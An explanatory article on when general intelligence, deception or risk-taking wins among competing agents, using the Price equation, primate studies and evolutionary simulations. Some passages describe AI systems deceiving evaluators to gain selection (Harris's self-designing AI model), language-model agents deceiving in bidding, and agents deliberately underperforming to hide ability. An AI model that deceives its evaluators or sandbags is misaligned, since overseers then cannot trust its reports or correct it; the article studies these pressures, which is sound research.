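# When General Intelligence Beats Cunning and Risk-Taking Among Competing Agents

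## What is being compared, and what does it mean for a trait to win?

Agents competing for something scarce, such as customers, promotions or resources, can win it by being better at the work, by deceiving or exploiting others, or by taking a gamble that happens to succeed. Biologists have studied these ways of winning in animals, economists and psychologists have studied them in firms and people, and AI researchers now study them in software. "Agent" here means anything that acts and does better or worse than its rivals as a result.

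Suppose a city buys office services every quarter and three sellers bid for the contracts. An examiner gives each seller ten trial jobs of different kinds, such as auditing accounts, translating a lease and repairing a database, and keeps the results private. The first seller completes nine jobs properly. The second completes six, tells the city it completed ten, and blames its later failures on the city's paperwork. The third completes three and offers to do a year's work at a fixed price so low that it will make a large profit if an untried method works and go bankrupt if the method fails.

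The first seller has the most general intelligence, the ability to solve many different kinds of problems well. The ten trial jobs are a proxy for it. Every study of general intelligence needs a proxy, such as exam results or a language model's accuracy. Psychologists often use the *g* factor, a statistical measure of how far scores on different tests rise and fall together. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, found the evidence from rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence in those animals, but argued that this interpretation of the *g* factor still needs validation.

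The second seller relies on cunning, which means gaining by deceiving or exploiting other agents instead of by doing the task better. This seller has close counterparts in software. In *Evolving Deception*, for example, Ying and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents bid against one another and measured how often they deceived. The third seller relies on risk-taking, which means choosing actions with a wider spread of outcomes, whether or not their average is higher. A sure profit of 10 and a coin toss for 20 or nothing have the same average, but only the coin toss is risky. The third seller's bid is not cunning, because it hides nothing. Its low score is not part of the gamble either, because a very able seller could place the same bid.

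### Capabilities and dispositions

The comparison is awkward because these traits are different kinds of things. General intelligence is a capability, while risk-taking is a disposition, something an agent tends to do when it has a choice. Cunning is a bit of both, because a seller needs some skill to invent a convincing record and must also be willing to use it.

The able seller could also start lying, and would probably lie better than the cunning one because it knows what a good audit looks like. It could also gamble, with a better idea of the odds. If it did either and won, whether to credit its intelligence or its conduct would depend on what the comparison holds fixed. Comparing an honest seller with an equally able liar tests the effect of lying, while comparing two honest sellers of different ability tests the effect of ability. The city is choosing between an able honest seller and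 a less able liar, who differ in both respects, so the result can't show how much either difference mattered.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between capabilities and dispositions in AI systems. It adds that the two may not be fully independent, since an agent might become more deceptive only after it can deceive reliably.

Deception sometimes takes no intelligence at all. *Catch me if you can*, a paper on dodging behaviour in wild mice, describes a daisy whose spots resemble female bee flies, so that males looking for a mate pollinate it. The daisy sits at the bottom of a four-level scale by the behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell, which runs from inborn mimicry to voluntary acts intended to deceive. Many animal cases fall in between. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* gives the example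 of ravens, which may appear to hide food in front of onlookers while keeping it in their beaks. Such tricks need not involve any idea of what the onlooker believes, since an animal can learn how others react without understanding why. The second seller's false total also takes little intelligence to produce, though keeping the story consistent through several years of contracts would take much more.

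### Rivals, complements or independent traits

Whether intelligence and cunning compete at all depends on how an agent comes to have them.

Skill and deceit may compete for limited effort. The psychologist Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, described the trade-off in terms of time: an animal that spends all morning on unproductive socialising must be at least twice as efficient a producer in the afternoon. Similarly, a seller that spends its evenings polishing a false record can't use that time to learn to audit. In this case, it is clear what winning means. Skill wins if the next hour earns more when spent on skill than on deceit, and loses if it earns less.

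Intelligence and cunning may instead be complements, each more useful when the other is present. Humphrey compared social life to chess, where a player must foresee several possible replies to each move and plan for all of them. Such planning helps both honest negotiators and swindlers. If that is right, selection for cunning will tend to raise intelligence too, and it makes little sense to ask which one wins.

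Or they may be independent. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, works out this case for AI systems that design their own successors. In his model a system can have any amount of capability and any amount of deceptiveness, and successors inherit the two separately. The rate at which a system spreads is a simple sum,

f = f_C + f_D,

where f_C is the part that comes from capability and f_D the part that comes from deceiving evaluators. Harris adds two conditions. The sum has a ceiling, and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy of itself that goes on copying itself unchanged. Under those conditions the population approaches the highest reachable value of both parts, because the sum is at its maximum only when each part is. Neither trait beats the other. In the city's market, the likely winner would be a fourth seller that completes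 nine jobs and lies about the tenth.

This model assumes that the traits are independent. In real agents, they may well draw on the same underlying ability but compete for the same time. Risk-taking raises the same issue, because an agent that judges odds better gains more from being free to gamble, but may also find more gambles worth refusing.

### Selection, fitness and the Price equation

Selection is any process that keeps, copies or promotes some agents and drops others according to how they fared. For it to change a population over time, agents must differ, they must pass on some of their differences, and those differences must affect which agents spread. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, take these conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin and build an experiment to meet them. Fitness is the rate at which a process keeps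 or copies an agent or strategy. It need not match usefulness or merit, so the seller that serves a city worst can still be fit if the city pays it the most.

The geneticist George Price found a compact way to describe what selection does to any measurable trait. In its simple form, the change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with relative fitness, plus the change that happens in transmission:

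Δz̄ = Cov(v, z) + E(v × d)

Here z is an agent's trait value, and v is its relative fitness, the number of successors it leaves divided by the average number. The term d is its successors' trait value minus its own, and E is the average over all the original agents. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. To calculate it, one multiplies each agent's differences from the average on the two quantities, then averages the products.

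Now suppose that sellers that win contracts open branches, which replace the original firms after a year. The gambling seller's method has failed, so it leaves no branches.

| Seller | Ability (jobs done out of ten) | Deception (false claims per bid) | Branches after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Cunning | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Gambling | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The average number of branches is 1, so relative fitness is the last column. Average ability is 6. The able seller is 3 above average in ability and exactly average in fitness, so the product of these two differences is 0. The cunning seller is average in ability, so its product is also 0. The gambling seller is 3 below average in ability and 1 below in fitness, so its product is 3. The covariance is (0 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 1, and if branches copy their parents exactly, average ability rises from 6 to 7. The same steps for deception give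 a covariance of 2, so average deception rises from 3 to 5.

Average ability rose in a year when the ablest seller made no headway. It rose only because the least able seller went bankrupt, and that seller failed because of its bet. If the bet had succeeded, leaving the gambling seller with two branches and the cunning one with none, average ability would have fallen from 6 to 5. A positive covariance therefore does not show that ability caused anything. Gardner (2020) similarly notes in *Price's equation made clear* that not every covariance is selection, although every kind of selection can be written as a covariance. When selecting for one trait also changes another, as here, the two are called correlated traits. Pilgrim and colleagues produced this effect on purpose in a market that charged agents only for the length of their output and ended up with inaccurate agents.

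The second term of the equation matters when copies are imperfect. Suppose the cunning seller staffs its two branches in a hurry, and each completes three trial jobs instead of six. Selection still adds 1 to average ability, but two of the three new firms score 3 points below their parent, which subtracts 2 from the average. The average therefore drops from 6 to 5. The gambling seller has no successors, so it has no weight in this term.

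Applying the equation to fitness itself gives Fisher's fundamental theorem. If every type has a fixed fitness and copies itself exactly, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean, so it can never fall. Harris derives this and then shows that it is no longer guaranteed once successors can differ from their parents.

Fixed fitness is a strong assumption when agents deal with each other. After a year, two of the three firms in the city's market exaggerate, and a purchasing office might well respond by checking claims. This is an example of frequency dependence, in which a strategy's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. Frequency dependence can help or hurt a trait. In the models in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013), deception lasts only if it works less well as it becomes more common.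 The Price equation still holds for each step, but one has to recalculate fitness each time.

"Winning" can therefore mean several things, which need not happen together. The cunning seller won the year in the sense that it left the most branches. Ability also won in the sense that its average rose. We can't tell from either result what the market will look like after twenty years. For the long run, Harris uses stricter terms: a trait takes over if its share of the population tends to one, dies out if its share tends to zero, and prospers if its share eventually stays above some floor. A trait can prosper without taking over, which is a common way for honest and dishonest strategies to coexist.

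### Where the question came from

Before the 1980s, most researchers thought intelligence had evolved to deal with physical problems such as finding food, remembering safe places and making tools. Humphrey was among the few who doubted it. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, where they had plenty of food, few predators and not much to do. Yet apes in laboratories could reason impressively, and he wondered what that ability was for. He thought most practical tricks spread through trial and error or imitation, which take little reasoning. Dealing with other members of the group was harder, because a monkey gains both from keeping its group together and from out-manoeuvring the others, who are adjusting their behaviour at the same time.

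Humphrey inferred from this a process he called a "ratchet". If animals that outwit their fellows leave more offspring, this ability spreads, rivals become cleverer, and outwitting them requires still more cleverness. He expected the process to stop when settling a social argument took more time than an animal could spare.

The primatologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten reprinted Humphrey's paper and others like it in a 1988 book, whose title gave the idea its name, the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. In one of the best stories of deceit, a young monkey saw an adult at a good food source and screamed as if under attack. His mother drove the adult off, leaving him the food. But Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, stresses that the hypothesis is as much about grooming, alliances and making up after fights. It is also distinct from Machiavellianism, the human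 personality trait of detaching oneself from ordinary morality to manipulate people. Humphrey thought the chief role of creative intellect was to hold society together. These researchers argued that life among other agents, including cunning ones, made intelligence worth having, not that cunning beats intelligence.

The evidence since then is mixed. Across primates, species with larger brains tend to live in larger groups, and Byrne reports that among Australian magpies, learning ability correlates with group size and even with breeding success. But brain size relative to body size follows diet more closely than social life. Great apes are better than monkeys at understanding what others are thinking, although several monkey species live in larger groups. The apes stand out for their technical skill with food and tools. Byrne concludes that the hypothesis is no longer tenable as a complete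 explanation. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, a recent paper, supports the same conclusion in animals far from the primates. Social competition looks like one of several pressures towards intelligence, and nobody has measured how much it contributes.

The question has come up again with AI agents. Hammond and colleagues list selection pressures among seven factors that can make groups of AI systems go wrong. They worry that competition could favour traits in AI systems that it may also have favoured in humans, such as deception and risk-seeking.

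### Four processes that select

Lessons from monkeys do not necessarily apply to software, because the two are selected by different processes. In natural selection, fitness means the number of surviving offspring, and no one chooses which traits spread. Inheritance is fairly faithful and mutations are mostly small, so a slight advantage can build up over many generations.

In a market, firms close when they run out of money, and expand or attract imitators when they make it. Pilgrim and colleagues, following the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, treat this as evolution too, and note that it can shape behaviour without any participant knowing. A firm can copy a rival's method within weeks, so a practice may spread faster than the firm that invented it grows.

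In a promotion, someone chooses people to fill a few posts, and nothing need be copied. The Price equation still applies because, as *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* explains, it compares the averages of any two groups whose members can be matched up. Here the two groups are the candidates and the people who got the posts. The covariance term shows which traits went with being chosen, and the transmission term shows how people change when they move, as when a good engineer becomes a poor manager. Nothing accumulates from one round to the next unless those at the top pick people like themselves or juniors imitate them.

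Developers' choice of models is the newest of the four. Hammond and colleagues distinguish it from training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. They liken training to the growth of a single organism. Selection between models happens when developers, users and regulators decide which ones to use, copy or ban. In Harris's model, fitness is the computing power that people allot to a system's descendants. Those descendants may have little in common with their parent after one generation, so the transmission term can outweigh selection.

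These processes also differ in whether an agent can fool the selector. A monkey that tricks its neighbour gains some food, but the trick spreads only if the food leads to more offspring. Managers and developers decide who advances, so an agent that deceives them directly raises its own fitness. Markets fall in between because a seller can mislead customers for as long as they keep paying, but deception cannot keep it in business once it runs out of money.

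## Does selection among interacting agents reward intelligence at all?

Humphrey's ratchet, in which clever rivals make more cleverness worth having, is hard to test on animals because nobody can rerun their evolution. Researchers can rerun the evolution of a simulated population repeatedly and record the advantages and disadvantages of intelligence in every generation. Selection in these simulations often favors intelligence, but under narrower conditions than the ratchet implies.

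### Telling cooperators from defectors

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated a population of artificial neural networks, small programs in which units called nodes pass numbers to one another. The networks played one of two games, round after round, against every other member of the population. In each round both players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and receive these payoffs:

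| Game | Both cooperate | Both defect | Defecting against a cooperator | Cooperating with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Snowdrift game | 5 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

When players meet only once in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so cooperation should fall to zero. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and both get through if either digs. Each would rather the other did the digging, but would dig alone rather than stay stuck. With these payoffs and a population of 50, cooperating and defecting give equal payoffs when about 23% of players cooperate.

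Each network had two input nodes, which received its own and its opponent's payoffs from the previous round, and an output node, which gave its probability of cooperating in the next. Mutations could add up to ten "cognitive" nodes to do the calculating between input and output, and up to ten "context" nodes to store the cognitive nodes' earlier states as memory. A network with neither could only always cooperate or always defect. McNally and colleagues used the number of added nodes as a proxy for intelligence, much as biologists compare species by brain size.

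A network's fitness was its average payoff per round minus a penalty for its nodes. Each generation had 50 networks. The fitter ones were more likely to leave offspring, and the offspring mutated. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each game, with 50,000 generations per run. They measured selection for intelligence as the covariance between fitness and node count in each generation, the first term of the Price equation.

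This covariance was highest when cooperation was rising above the level expected from players who meet only once. The prisoner's dilemma illustrates why. If everyone else defects, a large network can do no better than defect too, and its extra nodes lower its fitness. Once some cooperation appears, it helps to be a conditional cooperator, which needs memory and some calculation to cooperate with agents it judges cooperative and refuse the rest. But when nearly everyone cooperates, there is little to learn about a partner, and networks that always cooperate do about as well without the extra nodes. These networks spread, defectors exploit them, and cooperation collapses until the cycle starts again.

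Intelligence did not make these populations more cooperative on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was somewhat lower when networks were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.23. In the snowdrift game, the correlation was 0.009, which is practically zero and statistically significant only because there were so many generations. In both games, cooperation fluctuated more when networks were larger. McNally and colleagues attribute these swings to the cycle in which conditional cooperators find each other and push cooperation up until it attracts exploiters.

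The two averages probably differ because different kinds of intelligent network do well in each game when cooperation is scarce. In the prisoner's dilemma, a tit-for-tat network, which copies its opponent's last move, has almost nobody to cooperate with then. The large networks that gain ground are "mean" ones that defect most of the time and cooperate selectively. The snowdrift game always has some cooperators, so more cooperative conditional strategies can gain from the start.

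Something like Humphrey's ratchet also appeared. In the snowdrift game, selection for intelligence became stronger as tit-for-tat-like networks became more common (a correlation of 0.20). In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened only when at least half of all moves were cooperative (a correlation of 0.55). Below that level, the correlation was slightly negative.

Some of the networks that evolved were "false cooperators", which cooperate at first and then switch to defecting. The same nodes that let a network recognise a good partner also let it pose as one, so in this model intelligence and cunning seem to support each other more than they compete. Node count is a weak proxy for general intelligence, though, because it measures how complicated a network's behaviour could be, and each network faced only one kind of problem. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues came closer to modelling understanding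 in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025). They designed an agent that infers what others want and believe, and cooperates with those it judges to be like itself. Cooperation emerged in their evolutionary simulations.

### When partners leave the work to the able one

A partner's response can also turn ability into a burden. McNamara and Wolf (2022), in *Social interaction can select for reduced ability*, modelled pairs that share the benefits of their joint effort, such as two parents feeding the same young. Each partner bears the cost of its own effort, and the same effort costs an able partner less. Both settle on whatever effort is best for themselves, given their own ability and what the other is doing. A partner's payoff is

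2E − E² − (2 − a)e^p

where e is its own effort, E is the pair's total effort (the benefit stops growing when this reaches 1) and a is its ability, from 0 to 1. The exponent p controls how steeply costs rise with effort. Suppose that everyone in a population has ability 0.5 and a single newcomer arrives with a different ability. The formula gives these results:

| p | Newcomer's ability | Newcomer's effort | Partner's effort | Newcomer's payoff |
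|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

At p = 1.25, the least able newcomer does best. An able one works so hard that its partner cuts back to 0.08, leaving the newcomer to do most of the work that benefits both. At p = 2, the last bit of effort is much more burdensome than the first, so a partner that cuts back soon gains little from cutting further. It keeps contributing, and greater ability is an advantage. At p = 1.5, selection leads to an intermediate level of ability.

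Selection for lower ability can make everyone worse off. At p = 1.25, each agent earns 0.60 when all have top ability and 0.29 when all have the lowest. Selection still lowers ability, because a newcomer with ability 0.5 would earn 0.68 in the top-ability population. Fisher's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it assumes that each type has a fixed fitness.

The decline in ability need not be complete. A newcomer with the highest ability would earn 0.36 among agents with the lowest ability, more than any of them. Populations could therefore split into a high-ability group and a low-ability group in McNamara and Wolf's simulations of asexual reproduction. With sexual reproduction, where the offspring's abilities always formed a single cluster, median ability fell to roughly zero at p = 1.25, regardless of its starting value.

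The model leaves out the effects of ability outside the shared task, and an agent working alone would always gain from being more able. It also assumes that partners can't choose each other and that each knows how able the other is, and both assumptions matter. If ability were hard to see, an able agent would gain by hiding it, so even shared work can give an intelligent agent a reason to deceive. McNamara and Wolf cite earlier models that predict this kind of deception, in which able individuals perform badly on purpose.

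### Thinking further ahead than a rival

In McNamara and Wolf's model, ability means giving up less to do a task. Humphrey's comparison with chess suggests another kind of ability, seeing further ahead than an opponent. Economists often model this with levels of reasoning. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player anticipates the levels below it, and so on. In an unfamiliar game, most people play like level 1 or 2, and few reach level 3.

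In *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, Stahl (1991) asked whether smarter players would drive out simpler ones. His "dumb" players always use one fixed strategy. His smart players know how common each kind of dumb player is and choose a good reply. Smart players at higher levels also anticipate the smart players below them. Types that earn more become more common.

In a game where careful reasoning leaves only one sensible strategy, all the smart players end up using it, but so do the dumb players who happened to start with it. From then on they get the same payoff, so neither group can displace the other. Stahl proved that smart players never drive out dumb ones in this model as long as smartness has an upper limit. If maintaining smartness reduces a player's payoff more at each higher level, until the reduction exceeds the most the game can give, the highest levels die out.

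Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, compared different kinds of games and assumed that thinking is free, which favours the smart. Even so, sophistication often failed to pay:

- In coordination games, where players want to match each other, every level above 0 picks the same option and earns the same amount.
- In games like Hawk-Dove, where two animals can fight or yield over food, it pays to do the opposite of what most others do. An advantage disappears as more players share it, and several levels survive together.
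- In what Mohlin calls Machiavellian games, the best reply to any strategy is a more cunning one, until the most cunning strategy of all. Here the highest levels take over, as the ratchet would predict.

The traveller's dilemma is a Machiavellian game. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 200. If the numbers match, each player receives that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other player receives the lower number minus 2. A level-1 player expects the opponent to choose at random and names 196. A level-2 player expects mostly level-1 opponents and names 195, which earns 197 against a level-1 player, who earns 193.

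But this advantage can disappear if players recognise each other's level. Mohlin assumes that players can see the level of anyone less sophisticated and can recognise their equals. He has equals play the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither gains by changing alone. In this game both name 2, so two level-2 players earn only 2 each, while a level-1 player who meets a level-2 player still earns 193. If these are the only two levels left, they do equally well when each makes up about half the population. The level-1 player benefits because level-2 players know it is incapable of a price war. Mohlin found similar results under two other assumptions about how equals play.

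In one three-option game, players who choose at random survive in large numbers. The best reply to random play is an option that earns nothing against itself. When most players have worked this out, they earn nothing from each other, while random players sometimes choose a better reply. The population settles at 15 random players out of every 19. Mohlin's *Evolution of theories of mind* (2012), the published version of the paper, concludes more generally that lower levels of reasoning coexist with higher ones under plausible conditions.

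Sometimes an ability helps an agent only while few others have it. In the minority game, an odd number of agents repeatedly choose between two rooms, and those in the less crowded room win. Wakeling and Bak (2001), in *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment*, found that agents with similar memories crowd into the same choices, which a lone "rogue" with a longer memory can exploit. *Enhanced winnings in a mixed-ability population playing a minority game* likewise reports that agents with large memories can win more than half the time when others have small ones. If every agent had a large memory, their average win rate would have to be below half, because winners are always in the minority.

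### What novelty changes

Stahl's lucky dumb players depend on the game staying the same. A population that plays one game forever can get by with a good habit, so it is a poor test of general intelligence. Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, therefore keep introducing new situations.

In their model, players take turns choosing between branches of a tree, and the last choice determines the outcome. The tree stays the same, but the outcomes at its ends are drawn from a pool that gains a new member at the start of each period. Each player knows its own preferences over the outcomes but not those of the others. Naive players treat each new game as a fresh case, respond only to their own payoffs in it, and learn from experience what works. Sophisticated players watch what others choose, infer their preferences, and use this knowledge in new games.

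A sophisticated player, who learns the other player's preferences, has far less to learn than a naive one, who learns each game separately. A game with two moves and two options at each move has four possible endings. Ten outcomes can be assigned to those endings in 10,000 ways, and 20 outcomes in 160,000 ways, each a different game. To predict the second player, the first needs to know only how that player ranks each pair of outcomes, which means 45 comparisons for ten outcomes and 190 for 20.

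Robalino and Robson proved that at intermediate rates of novelty, a sophisticated strategy takes over the population, even if sophistication carries a small fixed penalty per game. The rate matters because others' preferences take time to learn. If new outcomes arrive too quickly, no player can learn those preferences fast enough, and if they arrive slowly enough, naive players can learn the games one by one. At intermediate rates, most games are new to a naive player, so it can't keep choosing well by luck. This reverses Stahl's result, although the naive players here are very limited. They learn from experience but never apply what they learn about an opponent in one game to another.

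Stahl had also considered a world of many games and thought that simple players might survive there. A dumb player could inherit a separate answer for every game or, if there were too many games, sort them into a few kinds and inherit one answer for each kind. The disagreement is therefore about how well a short list of rules can cover new situations. Qi and Vul, in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, side with Robalino and Robson, arguing that the games researchers usually study are too simple to require reasoning about other minds, but that variable games do require it.

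A changing environment can favour generality outside games as well. Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing (2017), in *How intelligence can change the course of evolution*, simulated foragers whose two kinds of food came and went with the seasons. Agents that couldn't learn evolved into specialists in one food or the other. Those that could learn evolved an inherited aptitude in between, from which they could adapt to either season, provided they learned fast enough for the length of the seasons.

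Novelty also separates two kinds of cunning. Robalino and Robson mention vervet monkeys that, when losing a fight, give the alarm call for a leopard, which makes everyone scatter. One monkey may understand that its rivals fear leopards, while another repeats a call that once worked by accident. Both do equally well in the next fight of the same kind, but only the monkey that understands its rivals can work out a new trick in an unfamiliar one. The conditions that reward intelligence may therefore reward intelligent deception too.

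### The cost of stopping to think

The models so far let an agent think for as long as it likes before it acts, but real rivals may not wait. In *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control*, Tomlin, Rand and colleagues (2015) simulated agents that live on food they find. An agent can automatically eat everything at once, or it can deliberate about how much to eat now and how much to store, which keeps its energy higher and steadier over time. But if two agents reach the same food together and only one is deliberating, the other gets the food.

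Each agent inherited a probability of deliberating. This probability started at zero, and in the simplest simulations the population evolved for 100,000 generations. Deliberation did best when agents and food were both scarce. A larger population meant more races for the same food, which deliberating agents lost. More food made saving less important. In some rich environments, the population stabilized with agents that deliberated part of the time.

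Deliberation could also destroy the conditions that favoured it. In one set of simulations, where well-fed populations grew, deliberation spread in small populations and made them larger. Larger populations had more races, which gave automatic agents the advantage again. In another set, deliberating agents with energy to spare made the environment richer, as people do through inventions. Automatic agents then flourished on the extra food. As deliberation declined, the environment became poor again, and the cycle repeated indefinitely.

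These results depend on the automatic agents' speed advantage. Tomlin and colleagues report similar outcomes whenever automatic agents win more than half of the direct races, so a deliberating agent that was just as fast would avoid the problem. The model favors deliberating agents by giving them the best possible plan for storing food, but handicaps them by not letting them notice that a rival is close and grab the food first. These agents had no way to learn when to stop thinking, which may be part of intelligence.

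When deliberation does spread, it need not serve cooperation. In *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, Mosleh and Rand (2018) found that selection favours either agents that always defect without deliberating or agents that cooperate by habit but use deliberation to spot when they would gain more by defecting and exploiting their partner.

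Gathering information takes time too. Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig (2015), in *The Janus face of Darwinian competition*, give the example of a hermit crab looking for a new shell. A crab on its own can inspect a shell thoroughly, but if another crab is nearby, inspecting it for too long may mean losing it. Their simulation replaces shells with urns whose average values are 1, 2, 3 or 4. An agent knows the value of its own urn and can draw samples from another before choosing. The samples vary around the average, so more draws give a better estimate. Populations of 1,024 agents evolved in three environments, with 100 runs in each:

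| Environment | What a rival can do | Sampling that evolved | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect competition | Nothing during the choice | Many draws, and more when samples varied widely | 3.12 |
| Direct competition | Take the urn that both are sampling | A moderate number of draws | 3.01 |
| Extreme competition | Take the agent's own urn and leave its own behind | One draw | 2.49 |

Competition reduced sampling, but ordinary direct competition did not stop it. When agents risked losing the new urn, they still chose well judged against perfect players, who would have averaged only 3.125 in that environment. When rivals could also take what an agent already had, sampling fell to the minimum, and every agent chose straight after its one required draw, however unreliable that draw was.

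In the extreme environment, two agents divide two urns between them, so their average payoff has to be about 2.5 however well they choose. Hintze and colleagues note that the agents' 2.49 is about what random choice would earn, but this is weaker evidence of poor choices than it may seem. The single draw and the tests against randomly generated opponents are better evidence that competition had made careful judgement useless. In those tests, the evolved agents chose about as badly as their opponents. Each agent gave up accuracy because one more draw would have given its rival time to take the better urn.

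## When does deceiving or exploiting others beat playing well?

A conditional cooperator does well by refusing partners that defect, which gives defectors a reason to hide what they do. But hiding takes effort, and it helps only while there are cooperators left to fool. Evolutionary models show how often lies have to work for liars to spread, and what happens to the liars afterwards. Similar models cover exploitation without lies, in which an agent can take an unfair share because its partner would lose even more by refusing.

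### How often a lie has to work

In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, the biologists Luke McNally and Andrew Jackson describe a very large population whose members meet in pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. A player that cooperates pays a cost c and gives its partner a benefit b. A player that defects pays nothing and gives nothing. There are three strategies:

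- Conditional cooperators make some mistakes, so they still cooperate with open defectors in a share s of their interactions.
- Honest defectors always defect and don't hide it.
- Tactical deceivers also always defect, but pay a cost d to hide it. With probability q, a conditional cooperator fails to see through them.

A tactical deceiver can get cooperation in two ways. Its partner may miss the deception, which has probability q, or may spot it and cooperate by mistake, which has probability (1 − q)s. Together these come to q + s − qs. If x_C, x_T and x_H are the population shares of conditional cooperators, tactical deceivers and honest defectors, the average payoffs per round are:

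| Strategy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | (b − c)x_C − c(q + s − qs)x_T − csx_H |
| Tactical deceiver | b(q + s − qs)x_C − d |
| Honest defector | bsx_C |

Suppose everyone is a conditional cooperator and earns b − c. An honest defector would earn only bs, which McNally and Jackson assume to be less, so open cheating can't spread. A lone tactical deceiver earns b(q + s − qs) − d, so it can invade if

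b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c.

Rearranged, the condition is

c − d > b(1 − q)(1 − s).

The left side is what a deceiver saves by secretly defecting instead of cooperating, and the right side is what it loses when partners detect the deception and refuse to cooperate.

Let b = 1.5, c = 0.5, s = 0.2 and d = 0.1. Cooperators then earn 1 per round, and a lone honest defector would earn 0.3. Compared with a cooperator, a deceiver saves 0.4 and loses 1.2(1 − q). It therefore spreads only if it escapes notice more than about two thirds of the time, and can die out even if it succeeds more often than it fails. A deceiver that succeeds half the time earns 0.8 and dies out, while one that succeeds 80% of the time earns 1.16 and spreads.

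Cooperators' ability matters here mainly because it reduces what they give up to cooperate. The deceiver's skill at the work makes no difference because it does none of the work. If the cooperators were good enough to provide the same benefit while giving up 0.3, a deceiver would save only 0.2 and would have to go undetected more than 83% of the time. Making fewer mistakes about partners helps less, since cutting s from 0.2 to zero raises the threshold only from 67% to 73%.

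### Why successful deceivers die out

Suppose deceivers escape notice 80% of the time. They earn more than cooperators in any mixture of the two, so cooperators die out. But once only deceivers are left, each earns −0.1, because hiding defections lowers their payoff and gains them nothing from partners that wouldn't cooperate anyway. An honest defector doesn't hide and earns 0. With these numbers, honest defectors start to earn more than deceivers once cooperators fall below about 10% of the population. Honest defectors eventually take over the whole population, although they could never have invaded the cooperators directly.

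A rise in deception, like the one among the language-model bidders in *Evolving Deception*, therefore doesn't show that deceivers will last. In this model, deceivers never last if q is fixed, because a low q keeps them from spreading and a high q lets them destroy the cooperation they depend on.

Cooperators and deceivers can coexist if cooperators get better at spotting deception as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson take the simplest case, q = 1 − x_T, in which deceivers almost always escape notice when they are rare and seldom do when they are common. Reputations and audits might improve detection in this way. If cooperators make up a share x of the population and deceivers the rest, the numbers above give cooperators an advantage of 0.4x(1 − 2x). Cooperators therefore earn more than deceivers when they are in the minority and less when they are in the majority, so the population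 settles at half of each. Everyone then earns 0.35, about a third of what a population of cooperators would earn. An honest defector would earn only 0.15, so it can't invade.

The mixture depends on d, the penalty for hiding. If d rises to 0.2, cooperators make up about 68% of the population. If it falls below 0.05, there is no stable mixture, and the population collapses into honest defection as before. A low penalty therefore hurts liars too in the long run, although no individual liar has any reason to raise its own.

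Detecting deception also requires someone to check. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, simulated 900 agents that could deceive, tell the truth, or investigate, which means telling the truth while spending resources to verify what others say. In their main setting, deceivers beat truth-tellers by 0.1, and investigators beat deceivers by 0.15. Truth-tellers beat investigators by 0.25 because they don't spend resources on checking. The three strategies therefore rise and fall in a cycle.

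Song and colleagues then fixed the strategies of some agents to represent AI systems that people might deploy against deception. On a grid where each agent dealt with four neighbours, permanent truth-tellers made deception more common. When they were 13% of the population, about 85% of the other agents deceived, because deceivers always had easy victims. Permanent investigators made deception less common, and when they were 29% of the population, about 66% of the others told the truth.

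### Deception among primates

If detection improves as deceivers spread, species that cooperate in more ways should also deceive more. McNally and Jackson tested this prediction on 24 primate species, including ten Old World monkeys and four apes. They scored each species from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. The reports of deception came from Byrne and Whiten's 1990 survey of primate researchers and from later papers.

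Their analysis allowed for how closely the species were related and for how much researchers had studied each one, because a well-studied species yields more reports of everything. It also included the neocortex ratio, the size of the brain's outer layer divided by the size of the rest of the brain. The table gives the estimated effects on the logarithm of the deception rate plus one, with standard errors, a measure of uncertainty, in brackets:

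| Data | Effect of one more kind of cooperation | Effect of the neocortex ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Free-ranging animals only | 0.96 (0.34) | 0.83 (0.63) |
| Captive animals included | 0.72 (0.23) | −0.04 (0.43) |

Cooperativeness predicted deception in both datasets, while neocortex ratio was not a significant predictor in either. Using neocortex volume instead led to the same conclusion. Earlier studies had linked deception in primates to neocortex size and measures of general intelligence, but this result suggests that opportunity may matter more than brainpower.

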